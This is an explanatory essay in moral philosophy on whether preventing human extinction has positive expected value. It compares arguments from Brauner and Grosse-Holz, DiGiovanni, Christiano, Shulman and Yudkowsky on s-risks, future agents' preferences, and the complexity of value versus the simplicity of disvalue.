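# Simple Disvalue, Complex Value and the Expected Value of Preventing Human Extinction

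## Why preventing extinction could be good or bad in expectation

Extinction risk reduction is any effort that lowers the probability that humanity dies out, for instance through a pandemic, a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. The ordinary reason to favour such work is that extinction would kill everyone alive. Some philosophers add a second reason, which they consider much stronger. If humanity survives, our descendants could live for millions or billions of years, and the good in their lives would far outweigh anything at stake in this century. That argument assumes that the long future would be good on balance. If it would be bad on balance, its enormous scale would count against survival. The dispute over the expected value of survival is about which of these is true, and it doesn't affect the ordinary reason.

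### Expected value with two futures

The expected value of an uncertain prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that survival can lead to only two futures, a good one worth +100 and a bad one worth −60, and that extinction leaves behind a world worth 0. Survival is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 60 = 52 if the good future has a probability of 70%, but −12 if that probability is 30%.

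The sign of survival's expected value also depends on how good or bad each future would be. If the good future still has a 70% probability but the bad one is worth −300, the expected value of survival is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, even though the good future is more than twice as likely. In general, if a good future worth *G* has probability *p* and the alternative is a bad future worth −*B*, survival has positive expected value when the odds of the good future, *p*/(1 − *p*), are greater than *B*/*G*, the ratio of the bad future's badness to the good one's goodness.

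The expected value of survival is the probability-weighted value of the futures in which humanity survives, minus that of the futures in which it doesn't. An effort that cuts the probability of extinction by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of that difference: +0.52 in the first case above, −0.2 in the last. Doing the work more effectively makes the result larger and never changes its sign. (Real efforts also have side effects, on international cooperation for example, which this product leaves out.)

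*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses gambles to define what it means for a whole future to be worth, say, 100. "Eutopia" means a future at least 90% as good as the best that humanity could feasibly reach. Calling eutopia more than twice as good as some other future means that a coin flip between eutopia and extinction soon is better than getting that other future for certain. Extinction is set at zero, and futures worse than extinction can be valued in the same way. Someone who thinks extinction is exactly as good as a gamble with a 37.5% chance of the +100 future and a 62.5% chance of the bad one values the bad one at −60.

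Moorhouse and MacAskill also distinguish "Surviving", the probability of avoiding a future of near-zero value this century, from "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if we avoid one. Work to prevent extinction increases Surviving. They focus on how far Flourishing falls below its maximum, but the more basic question here is whether it is above zero.

### Longtermism and the total view

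Longtermists care most about this arithmetic. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley defend a strong form of longtermism. They argue that in many situations, the most important feature of our actions is their impact on the long-run future. Their argument starts from the number of people who could exist in the future and adds the moral claim that consequences matter equally whenever they occur.

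Even a cautious estimate of the expected number of future lives is large. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism assumes a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with at least ten billion lives in each century. A billion years is 10⁷ centuries, so survival would mean at least 10¹⁷ lives, and a 0.1% chance of that gives at least 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion, lives in expectation.

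None of this implies that more future people would be a good thing. Someone could accept every step of the argument and conclude that the long future matters mainly because terrible things might happen in it on a vast scale. In an essay for the Sentience Institute, one researcher argues for a "cautious longtermism", in which we make sure that the future we would build is worth living in before we settle the universe. The researcher reports raising the matter with many longtermists, most of whom had never explicitly considered whether human expansion has positive expected value.

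Turning numbers of people into an amount of good or bad requires a view in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. Most of the dispute assumes the total view, where the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing in it. Adding a being with a wellbeing of +5 makes the world better by 5, however many beings already exist, and adding one at −5 makes it worse by 5. Brauner and Grosse-Holz adopt this view for their central argument in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They interpret wellbeing broadly enough that it can include satisfied preferences and more complicated goods as well as pleasure and pain.

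Other views give different sums. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold. Three lives at +3 are worth 9 on the total view, but with a threshold of 5 they are worth 3 × (3 − 5) = −6. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes the Asymmetry as the view that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating a life with more good than suffering is at best neutral. On that view, happy descendants add no value, however many there are, and miserable ones subtract it, so new lives can't make survival worth having. On the total view, the outcome is open because the value of future lives can add up to a positive or negative total.

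### Why settled space decides the sum

In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimates the expected number of future lives at around 10³⁰, compared with the roughly 10¹¹ people who have lived so far. Nearly all of this total comes from scenarios in which humanity spreads to other planets, stars and galaxies, and most people exist in digital form. Even with extremely pessimistic assumptions about how likely those scenarios are, he still gets about 10²⁸.

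If humanity stays on Earth, the Global Priorities Institute's figures of ten billion lives a century for a billion years give a total of 10¹⁷ lives, even if we treat those figures as certain. Newberry's pessimistic number is a hundred billion times larger. The number of lives isn't a measure of their total value, but earthbound futures would matter much to that total only if the average life in settled space were something like a hundred billion times closer to neutral than the average life on Earth, or if the good and bad lives in space cancelled almost perfectly.

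Shulman, in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), notes that the Sun puts out many orders of magnitude more energy than life on Earth uses, that animal nervous systems use only part of what life does, and that very efficient computers might run the equivalent of a nervous system on far less. Life as we know it therefore produces pleasure and pain at a very low density compared with what is technically possible. The upper limit is much higher for both, and Baum (2016), in *The Ethics of Outer Space*, also stresses that space has room for vastly more good or bad than Earth does.

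Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that nearly all the expected value or disvalue of a future with humanity lies in futures with space settlement. They count any settlement that originates from human civilization, including cases where humans have lost control to an artificial intelligence. An appendix covers futures in which humanity stays on Earth, and even there the answer depends largely on wild animals. Humanity's main effect on them so far has been to reduce their numbers by destroying habitat, which is a benefit if their lives are bad on balance and a loss if they are good.

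The sum now simplifies. Let *s* be the probability that a surviving humanity settles space, *V* the average value of the futures in which it does, *E* the average value of the futures in which it stays on Earth, and *W* the value of a world without us. The expected value of survival is

*sV* + (1 − *s*)*E* − *W*.

Since *E* is tiny beside *V*, the middle term drops out unless *s* is itself minute. What remains is the contribution of settled futures minus the value of a world without us. If the universe would stay empty after our extinction, *W* is about zero and the sign of the whole expression is simply the sign of *V*. (It might not stay empty, since other beings could settle it in our place.)

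Extrapolating from the present world seems to tell us little about whether *V* is positive or negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which humanity, roughly as it is now, spreads through space along with its farmed and wild animals. The expected value is positive if they weight each being's welfare by its number of neurons, because happy humans dominate, but negative if they weight it by the square root of that number, because suffering wild animals dominate. With the square root, a creature with a million times as many neurons as another counts only a thousand times as much, so very numerous small animals can dominate the total. Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't claim to know which rule is right, and they add that changing some of their other low-confidence assumptions could also flip the sign.

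### Weighing good and bad, and counting them

Value is whatever makes a future better in itself, and disvalue is whatever makes it worse in itself. Severe suffering is the standard example of disvalue. People disagree about how to trade one against the other. On a symmetric view, a unit of happiness offsets an equal unit of suffering. On a suffering-focused view, preventing suffering, or its worst forms, has more weight than creating happiness. DiGiovanni describes milder and stronger versions of the suffering-focused view. On the milder ones, enough good can make up for an increase in suffering, but on the strongest, no amount of good can make up for an increase in the most intense kinds.

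A future with 10 units of happiness and 8 of suffering is worth 10 − 8 = +2 on a symmetric view and 10 − 24 = −14 on a view that gives suffering three times as much weight as happiness. This comparison is only meaningful if the units are defined independently of the moral view. Shulman warns that some people build a moral weighting into their unit of pain. He suggests defining the units by things like agents' choices and the quantity of neural activity involved, so that the weighting is a separate and visible step.

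Suffering-focused writers also coined the term "s-risks" for the outcomes they most want to avoid. DiGiovanni uses Althaus and Gloor's definition, "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". His nearest historical comparison is factory farming, which by 2020 was killing about 70 billion land animals a year, but an s-risk would be far larger. He thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction. They can still affect the expected value of preventing extinction, because a 1% chance of a future worth −10,000 outweighs a 99% chance of one worth +100.

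Futures of this kind are easy to overlook. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* shows that it would make sense to care only about existential risk (extinction and comparably final disasters) if likely futures were either extremely good or comparatively worthless. The paper rejects that assumption for other reasons, but s-risks don't fit it either, because their value is neither extremely high nor close to zero.

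A strongly suffering-focused view nearly settles whether preventing extinction is good or bad in expectation. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that on such a view space settlement has negative expected value, at least if the universe is otherwise empty. A symmetric view settles much less, because it specifies how to weigh happiness against suffering but not how much of each there will be. If we swap the amounts in the example above, so that the future holds 8 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, its value on the symmetric view is −2.

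Brauner and Grosse-Holz use a small table of invented numbers in which either good or indifferent actors end up in control of the future. On what they call a balanced view, which values creating good things as well as preventing bad ones, settlement is worth +100 under good actors and −5 under indifferent ones. At even odds the average is +47.5, and it stays positive as long as good actors have at least about a one-in-twenty chance. But the result depends heavily on the −5. If that figure were −150, the average at even odds would be −25, even though the view would still weigh happiness against suffering in the same way. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the true value of indifferent futures is much closer to zero than that of good futures, because of what future agents will want, but their critics doubt this.

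The few main texts on this topic all bear on whether it takes more to make a future good than to make it bad. Shulman argued in 2012 that, by default, we should expect pleasure and pain to take the same energy to produce. Brauner and Grosse-Holz made a broader case for survival in 2018, and DiGiovanni answered them in 2021, arguing that value may need many conditions at once while severe suffering needs few. Chi's *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk* (2024) makes a similar point to people who assume that good and bad are roughly symmetric. Moorhouse and MacAskill argued in 2025 that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best we could achieve.

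## What future agents will intend and what they will cause by accident

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect a future run by indifferent agents to be close to neutral and one run by benevolent agents to be very good. They base this on what the "future agents" who control the long future will be able to do and what they will want, rather than extrapolating from the humans and animals alive today. These agents might be biological humans, digital minds or machines.

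Future agents will probably have much more powerful tools than we do. Tools make it easier to act on a preference, whether kind or cruel. Someone who finds an injured stranger today can phone for an ambulance, whereas an ancestor would have had to carry the stranger home and nurse them. Tools also make it easier to cause harm, much of it unintended. People developed the technology of factory farming because they like meat, not to hurt animals. As tools improve, the state of the world depends more on the preferences of their users.

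Some of those preferences will be about others. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call a preference self-regarding if it depends on how the outcome would affect the agent, and other-regarding if it doesn't. Parents' wish for their children to be happy is other-regarding, because parents want this even if they would never find out about it. Other-regarding preferences can also be hostile. A soldier who wants the enemy dead so that his side can take their land has a self-regarding preference, but one who has nothing to gain and wants them to suffer out of hatred has an other-regarding one. The distinction matters because beings without power depend on how the powerful feel about them.

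### Why opposed preferences should be rare

Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare the other-regarding preferences of future agents with our "reflected" preferences, the ones we would hold after thinking about ethics as long and as well as we wanted. If the two are parallel, future agents want what we would want. If they are anti-parallel, future agents value exactly what we would disvalue. If they are orthogonal, future agents care about things we would be neutral about. Real preferences can fall anywhere between these cases.

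If future agents care about moral reflection, they will have better conditions for it than we have. They will probably be more intelligent, with more philosophy to draw on and more time to think, and they may have machines that let one being feel another's experiences. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect this to bring their preferences closer to the ones we would have after reflection. If future agents don't reflect, or if reflection leads different agents to different conclusions, their preferences may drift. Because the space of possible preferences is vast, the results should be unrelated to what we value and hardly ever its exact opposite. The standard example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips and has no particular aversion to flourishing life.

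Geometry supports the claim about drift. Each set of preferences can be treated as a direction in a space with one dimension for each thing an agent could care about. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 for perfect agreement, −1 for perfect opposition and 0 for orthogonality. For two random directions in *n* dimensions, the cosine averages zero and is typically about 1/√*n* in size, so with 10,000 dimensions it is around 0.01. Random preferences are therefore nearly always close to orthogonal. But agreement is exactly as rare as opposition, so drift alone can't produce more parallel preferences than anti-parallel ones. Any surplus has to come from reflection or from what humans pass on.

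In an appendix, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the preferences humans would pass on are mostly kind. Most people would, other things being equal, like all humans and animals to be happy, and far fewer have a general wish for suffering. Societies ban hurting at least some others, but they don't ban helping. If 5% of a society want to torment some powerless group and 95% object, fewer than 5% will do it, because the majority will outlaw it. Another test would compare how much money people spend on kind and on cruel preferences. Some state budgets clearly serve kind ones, and the only example of cruel spending that Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer is a part of military spending. They admit that the balance is hard to quantify.

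The point about bans depends on the majority holding power. DiGiovanni, in his guide to s-risks, cites research in which sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), so people who want others to suffer may be unusually inclined to seek power and unusually good at getting it. The desire for retribution is more common than sadism. Many people feel that those who break basic moral rules deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter or reform them, and DiGiovanni thinks this feeling may well last because it has such a long history. Agents could also create suffering as a threat without valuing it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think few resources would go into blackmail because it leaves everyone worse off. DiGiovanni is less sure, because the known causes of war between rational opponents could also apply to advanced AI systems. Cruel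 preferences may still be rare, but the share of resources used to satisfy them could exceed the share of people who hold them.

The claim about reflection is also open to doubt. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* rejects two arguments for expecting future people to converge on the right moral views and act on them, one based on present moral agreement and the other on moral progress so far. But that convergence is supposed to lead to a mostly great future, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz need much less, since future agents could have values far from the best ones and still prefer happiness to misery.

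DiGiovanni's 2021 reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz makes a different objection. Even if we can expect future people to run the future better than we would because they know more about ethics, the future may still not be good on balance. He also expects every lasting civilization to be biased towards spreading life, because people who thought life wasn't worth its suffering would tend to leave fewer descendants. On a suffering-focused view, then, a future could be bad even if its inhabitants held refined versions of the values most people hold now.

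### Effort aimed at making the world good

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that most of the future's resources may serve orthogonal ends. They remain optimistic because a small share of resources, used deliberately to create value, could matter more than all the rest. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had argued more generally in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that a world's goodness depends mostly on how much explicit effort goes into making it good, even when that effort is relatively small.

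Christiano says the future might be good because self-interested people bargain for a world they enjoy, or because altruists use their influence to create a good one. He values happy people linearly, so that twice as many are twice as good, and on those values he thinks altruists would create far more value with the same resources. Self-interested people have no reason to create as many happy people as the available resources could support, and self-interest doesn't ensure that new minds will enjoy living. A selfish civilization might fill the universe with automation that feels nothing, or with minds that want to survive but don't enjoy being alive. Christiano suspects that altruists would still produce most of the value if they had only 1% of the resources.

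He also describes his answer to this part of the question as "mostly vague hand-waving". The 1% figure compares one source of value with another and does not estimate how much harm the other 99% of resources might do.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a reason why deliberate effort would be so productive. Future agents may create "sentient tools", such as farmed animals, insects for making other planets habitable, robots with feelings, or simulated people for research and entertainment. A sentient tool is designed to do a job, so it will feel whatever is most efficient for that job. Someone who wanted to create happiness for its own sake could design minds solely for that purpose. The human body is a poor design by that standard, because the brain uses only about 20% of its energy, conscious experience uses a fraction of that, and peak experiences use a smaller fraction still. Minds designed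 for happiness or for suffering could therefore produce it orders of magnitude more efficiently than minds designed for work.

Some invented numbers show how the parts of the argument combine. Suppose that 1% of all resources serve parallel preferences, a fortieth of that (0.025%) serves anti-parallel ones, and the rest goes to other things. A unit of deliberate effort produces 1,000 units of happiness or of suffering, depending on its aim. A unit spent on other things causes *c* units of suffering as a by-product. The average value of a unit of resources is then

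0.01 × 1,000 − 0.00025 × 1,000 − 0.98975 × *c* ≈ 9.75 − 0.99*c*,

which is positive as long as *c* is below about 9.85. The future can be good even though almost nobody in it is trying to make it good, provided that by-product suffering stays under roughly 1% of what a unit of deliberate effort produces. If by-products were only ten times weaker than deliberate effort, *c* would be 100 and the average about −89.

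The powerful agents should mostly do well. They will use their tools to satisfy their own preferences, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect a civilization that survived long enough to settle space to be good at cooperation. But sentient tools could vastly outnumber their makers, so total welfare may depend mainly on how the tools fare. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list two key open questions about this future, which are how well sentient tools would fare by default and how large side-effects would be relative to intended effects. Overall, they judge that space settlement has positive expected value on most views on which only individuals' wellbeing matters, but not on an overwhelming majority.

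### Forty to one or ten to one

The 40 to 1 ratio in that example is Brauner and Grosse-Holz's guess at how much more future agents will spend on altruistic than on "anti-altruistic" aims. They use it to address the narrower question of whether a surviving humanity would relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe than it would create. If so, even someone who sees no value in creating happy beings might have a reason to want humanity to survive.

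They assign a 20% probability to the possibility that, with more knowledge and reflection, we would conclude that the universe is already full of beings or things we care about. They assume that future agents would then spend 25% of their altruistic resources on reducing the disvalue they found there, and that a unit of resources can relieve as much disvalue as it can create. Anti-altruistic effort creates new disvalue with 1/40, or 2.5%, of the resources spent on altruistic and anti-altruistic aims combined. The share spent on relief is 20% × 25% × (1 − 1/40), or about 4.9%, which they round to 5%. On these assumptions, humanity would relieve about twice as much disvalue as it creates. They call the inputs wild guesses and the result an upper bound, since the universe might not contain enough suffering to absorb a quarter of all altruistic effort.

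DiGiovanni grants every other step but thinks the ratio should be at most 10 to 1. At 10 to 1, new disvalue gets 10% of the resources and relief gets 5% × 0.9 = 4.5%, so humanity creates more than twice as much disvalue as it relieves. With the other inputs fixed, the break-even ratio is 21 to 1, and nobody could rule out ratios on either side of it. The other guesses affect the result as much. If the probability that the universe is already full of such beings were 10% instead of 20%, relief at 40 to 1 would get 2.4% of the resources, slightly less than the 2.5% that goes to creating disvalue.

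Part of this disagreement is about what to call altruistic. DiGiovanni expects the agents who spread furthest to favour existence, and to "help" alien beings in ways that increase both the amount of life and the suffering in it. From a suffering-focused standpoint, such help does harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz measure altruism against the preferences we would have after reflection, and by that measure the same help might count as good. DiGiovanni sees no reason to think reflection would lead us to favour spreading life. He still counts the possibility of rescue as a point in favour of survival, but not a large enough one.

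The estimate also omits new suffering that nobody creates on purpose, even though Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves note that some of the most discussed risks of vast future suffering are side-effects.

### Harm that nobody intends

About 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, according to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. They judge that the animals' suffering outweighs the benefit to humans of eating meat, and that slavery and wars over resources also harmed the victims more than they helped those who gained. Factory farming exists despite some sympathy for the animals. Most people around the world say they are concerned about farmed animals' welfare, although the data are limited and indirect questioning suggests that the real concern may be much weaker. DiGiovanni adds that anyone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would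 prevent a large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong. He worries that artificial minds, which are even stranger to us than animals are, could be the next victims.

DiGiovanni's guide describes how such harm could happen on a much larger scale if future agents force enormous numbers of digital minds to do the computing that an interstellar civilization needs. Slaveholders mostly wanted labour and didn't care about the suffering that came with it, and the owners of digital workers might be the same. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer at all.

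Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of those minds led a life of severe suffering, there would be 10¹⁶ sufferers, about a hundred thousand times the number of humans who have ever lived. They use the term "astronomical suffering outcome" for cases where even a small fraction of a population suffers more than all the beings in Earth's history. Such a future might still be good overall on a symmetric view if the other minds were happy, but it would be a catastrophe on the strongest suffering-focused views.

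Research could also cause suffering. A civilization planning on a cosmic scale might run detailed simulations to make accurate forecasts. For instance, it could simulate the evolution of many kinds of life to predict what alien civilizations are like, and countless generations of simulated creatures would starve or be eaten. If the simulations were detailed enough for those creatures to have feelings, their suffering would be real. Removing it might spoil the results or take more effort than the researchers thought worthwhile. Forecasts are useful for many different goals, so this danger doesn't depend on a civilization having particular values.

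Future agents might also spread wildlife to other planets, by making the planets habitable or by sending out microbes that could later evolve into animals. DiGiovanni thinks the incentives to create biological life may be weak in the long run. But many people value undisturbed nature for its own sake, and digital minds wouldn't be a substitute for it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz model humanity settling space with its animals. The result is positive when they weight animals by neuron count and negative when they use the square root of neuron count, which shows how much could depend on very small creatures. They use estimates of 100 million to 10 billion insects and spiders for every human. If each has a millionth as many neurons as a human, then together they would be equivalent to 100 to 10,000 humans for every actual human when weighted by neuron count, and 100,000 to 10 million when weighted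 by the square root. Even under the first rule, then, happy humans can dominate the total only if there are far fewer insects per human in the future, or if the average insect's life is much closer to neutral than a human's.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect animals to become less numerous relative to humans. Their low-confidence assumptions include the future number of insects per human, the moral weight of insects, how good or bad human and insect lives are, and the probability that humanity will eventually improve the lives of wild animals. Their model excludes digital minds, which could make up most of the future population.

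DiGiovanni's 2021 reply compares the wild animal suffering that humanity might end on Earth with the suffering it might create elsewhere. People with a suffering-focused view might want humanity to survive so that it could one day end the suffering on Earth. But suppose a surviving humanity has a 0.0001% chance of spreading wildlife to a million Earth-sized planets, or of running simulations on the same scale. In expectation, this adds one Earth's worth of suffering, as much as would continue on Earth if humanity died out. Humanity would therefore have to end all wild animal suffering on Earth just to break even.

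This shows how easily a remote possibility in space can cancel a certain benefit on Earth, but DiGiovanni offers the one-in-a-million chance as a conservative assumption and doesn't derive it. If the real chance were one in a billion, the expected addition would be a thousandth of an Earth. The same arithmetic applies to unlikely good outcomes. A one-in-a-million chance that humanity relieves the suffering of wild animals on a million planets that already have life would remove one Earth's worth of suffering in expectation. The result depends on how probable the large good outcomes are compared with the large bad ones, and the calculation puts a number on only one of the bad ones. On a symmetric view, moreover, an extra planet of wildlife is bad only if wild animals' lives are bad on balance, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz think we know too little about those lives to be sure.

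### How competition could change values

Whether future agents prevent such harm will depend partly on how competition shapes their values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss the worry that competition will remove altruism. Human altruism probably evolved as a shortcut. Our ancestors couldn't work out which kind acts would help spread their genes, but in small tribes of relatives many kind acts did, so people who simply enjoyed helping had an advantage. A sufficiently rational agent could instead cooperate exactly as much as benefited it. In the long run, natural selection might leave only agents who want power for themselves and their descendants.

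Sotala and Gloor see a danger beyond selfishness. They argue that evolutionary and game-theoretical forces may push civilization in effectively random directions, and that random changes are likely to be bad for the things humans value. They infer that "freewheeling development" could eventually produce massive suffering, though they say this isn't guaranteed.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also accept that values might drift at random, which is why they expect so many orthogonal preferences. The disagreement is about what happens after values drift. If random change destroys what we value and puts nothing that matters in its place, the future's value falls towards zero. It falls far below zero only if the new civilization also creates many beings who suffer, as it would if it needed large numbers of workers, simulations or animals and didn't care how they felt. So we can't tell how bad the result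 would be just from knowing that the change is random.

Christiano doubts that competition favours selfishness. Anyone who cares about the far future, for whatever reason, has a motive to survive, gather resources and keep rivals from taking over. An altruist who wants to fill the universe with happy people would therefore start out much like someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Christiano argues that selection instead rewards patience. He expects the long-term part of human preferences to be mostly decent. He thinks a world shaped by humanity's collective long-term interests might be worse than one shaped by his own values by a factor of perhaps 10, but probably not 1,000. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite Shulman's point that agents who want to create value would be at only a very slight disadvantage in a race to settle space. They also think future generations could coordinate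 to stop harmful selection.

Patient agents aren't necessarily kind, however. DiGiovanni points out that a paperclip maximizer or a superintelligent sadist would be patient, and that a dictator who expected to live forever would have selfish reasons to plan far ahead. He also notes that people who care about the distant future today, such as climate activists, tend to be altruistic. Christiano's argument explains why altruists might keep their influence, but it applies equally to patient people with worse aims.

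Brian Tomasik, a writer who works on reducing suffering, thinks Christiano's reasoning is valid but warns against relying heavily on theory. Humane values have only mild control over the world today, so he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future. Past declines in violence, oppression, disease and poverty might suggest a better trend. *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, a survey of arguments about human expansion, counts them on the positive side, but its overall verdict is that the expected value is "not highly positive". That verdict is mainly an average of several sets of estimates, adjusted for other people's views, so it is better evidence of what informed people think than of what will happen. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that future agents could have anything from no other-regarding preferences to even more than we do, but they expect such preferences to make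 up a considerable share of what those agents want.

### What a little concern could buy

Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that even a little concern for sentient tools could prevent much of the accidental harm to them. If a happy tool takes about as many resources to make and run as a miserable one, a slight preference for happy tools will be enough for makers to choose them. They acknowledge that happy tools would take far more resources if suffering turned out to be very important for doing certain tasks well. Even then, they expect that makers could avoid most of the suffering and keep most of the productivity.

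Suppose that the makers will give up 1% of their output for the sake of their tools. If removing 90% of the suffering takes 0.5% of output and removing the rest takes another 20%, they will make the first improvement and refuse the second. A little concern would then prevent most of the suffering, but with enough minds the remaining tenth could still be astronomical. The difficulty of preventing suffering is also decisive in DiGiovanni's guide: if it is very easy to design digital workers who hardly suffer, an s-risk of this kind is unlikely by default, but if it isn't, some agents won't have enough incentive to make the effort.

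Weak concern for animals may do more for farmed animals than for wild ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect plant-based and lab-grown meat to become cheaper to produce than meat from animals, and DiGiovanni finds it plausible that factory farming will end once avoiding meat is the easiest option. Helping wild animals, by contrast, would take a large coordinated effort, against resistance from people who want to leave nature alone, so weak concern might achieve very little for them.

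The argument that intended good will outweigh the rest also shows, at most, that future agents will put more effort into creating value than into creating disvalue. To conclude that they will create more value, we have to assume that a unit of effort produces about as much value as disvalue. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say this is considerably uncertain. Minds designed without evolutionary pressure might be equally efficient at producing either. But minds designed to suffer might suffer with special intensity, and many people think that preventing suffering becomes more important the worse it gets. If altruistic effort exceeds anti-altruistic effort by 40 to 1, the advantage disappears once a unit of effort produces 40 times as much disvalue as value. At DiGiovanni's ratio of 10 to 1, a factor of ten is enough, even before we subtract any unintended harm.

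## What it means to call value complex and disvalue simple

DiGiovanni doubts that a unit of effort would produce as much value as disvalue, because he thinks value is complex and disvalue is simple. Complexity of value is the claim that we can't reduce what is worth wanting to one or a few simple properties such as pleasure. Simplicity of disvalue is the claim that a simple state, such as intense pain, is enough to make a future very bad.

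Calling value complex is a claim about how many things make up value, while calling disvalue simple is a claim about how little it takes to make a future bad. Someone could believe in as many basic evils (pain, cruelty, betrayal, delusion and so on) as basic goods and still agree that pain alone is enough to make a future bad.

### Four claims about complexity

In a 2021 reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, DiGiovanni writes that complex value can't be reduced to a few properties, is "conjunctive", may require many orders of magnitude more resources than simpler goals, and is fully achieved only in rare futures. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

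We can make the claim about reduction precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that specifies a thing. A program of a few lines can print the first billion digits of π, so those digits have low complexity. If we roll a ten-sided die a billion times, almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of results can print that list. Value is complex in this sense if even its shortest full description is long.

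A conjunctive outcome requires every condition on a list to hold, while a disjunctive one requires only one of them. For example, a soup is safe to eat only if all its ingredients are safe, and it is poisonous if any one of them is poisonous.

How long something takes to describe doesn't determine how much it costs. A solid gold cube one metre across is easy to describe but would be very expensive, while a forest takes far longer to describe and grows by itself.

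The last claim is about the share of possible futures that contain something, with each future weighted by its probability. If we toss a fair coin 100 times, about 96% of the possible sequences have between 40 and 60 heads, and only one in about 10³⁰ has 100 heads.

"A hundred heads" is a short description of a very rare result. A conjunctive outcome can be common. A human body needs a working heart, liver, lungs and many other parts, but billions of humans are alive because these parts develop together. Winning at least one of three national lotteries is disjunctive but rare. For someone who thinks that only pleasure matters, the best future has a very short description: a universe full of hedonium (hypothetical matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy). Hardly any futures would contain much hedonium unless somebody deliberately made it. So even if suffering has a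 short description, we can't conclude that it will be common or easy to create without knowing what would cause it.

### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

The complexity claim comes mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who asked what would happen if we gave a very powerful machine a goal. His argument starts with natural selection, which favours whatever gets genes copied. Our ancestors knew nothing about genes, so instead of aiming to copy them, they evolved many separate desires, such as those for sweet food, sex, friends, status and the safety of their children, which tended to spread their genes in the places where they lived. We want these things for their own sake, even when they don't spread our genes, as when a couple has sex using contraception.

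Yudkowsky illustrates the variety with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. A sceptic might say that some of these are only means to others, and that perhaps we want freedom because free people are happier. Yudkowsky replies that this only seems plausible for agents with little power. Someone who cared only about happiness might promote freedom if they could change the world only slightly, but if they could do anything, they would build an enormous number of brains and set them all to maximum happiness. If we would miss freedom in that world, we want it for more than the happiness it brings.

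He also argues that a full description of what we want would be long. Suppose we ask an AI to create worthwhile happiness. It offers to fill the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. We object, so it suggests a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and then a human in a perfect simulation. We explain that friends should be real, and it asks what makes a friendship good. Each answer adds something that the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any clever principle to shorten the description much, because most long strings of data have no shorter description. Among strings of 1,000 bytes, only about one in 10²⁴ has a description of 990 bytes or less. But human values may be an exception, like the digits of π, which look random but can be generated by a short program.

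Yudkowsky also claims that value is fragile, meaning that a small error in its description could destroy nearly all of it. If the full description took 1,000 bytes, a machine given only 950 of them might create none of the value, rather than 95% of it. For example, the description might cover everything about a good life except that somebody has to be conscious to live it. If it left out boredom, the machine might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

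Value is fragile only if goods depend on each other, as all of them plausibly depend on consciousness. Having many separate ends isn't enough, because if ten goods each contributed a tenth of the total, losing one would leave 90%. Few other items on Frankena's list seem as essential to the rest as consciousness. A universe of happy, loving, well-informed people who never had an adventure would lack something, but it would be far from worthless. Yudkowsky is thinking of agents so powerful that any good missing from their goals might disappear completely. The present world falls short on every item on the list, yet most people don't consider it worthless. And even in his example of a universe without consciousness, where all value is lost, nobody suffers, so the universe's value is zero rather than negative.

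### Whether reflection would simplify our values

The computer scientist Wei Dai accepted that our apparent values are complex but questioned whether our real ones are. On one account, our real values are those we would endorse in reflective equilibrium, after adjusting our principles and our intuitions about particular cases until they agreed. Evolution explains why we have so many drives, but we might not endorse all of them. Wei Dai suggested that most of our apparent values could be mere behaviour, which we would discard after enough reflection.

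He gave boredom as an example. He gets bored, and sometimes wishes he got bored less easily. When he asked himself why he might object to a future where everyone enjoyed the same thing over and over, the main reason he found was that he dislikes things that are too easy. He suspected that this dislike came from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, and he didn't want to base his values on that.

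One reader replied that the result of reflection depends heavily on its starting point. Someone who starts by guarding against oversimplified values will end up with different values from someone who starts by dropping that guard. Wei Dai agreed that people could diverge, but this is also a problem for Yudkowsky, because his evolutionary argument is about humans in general. A person with a strong intuition that morality is simple might end up with simple values without being mistaken about them.

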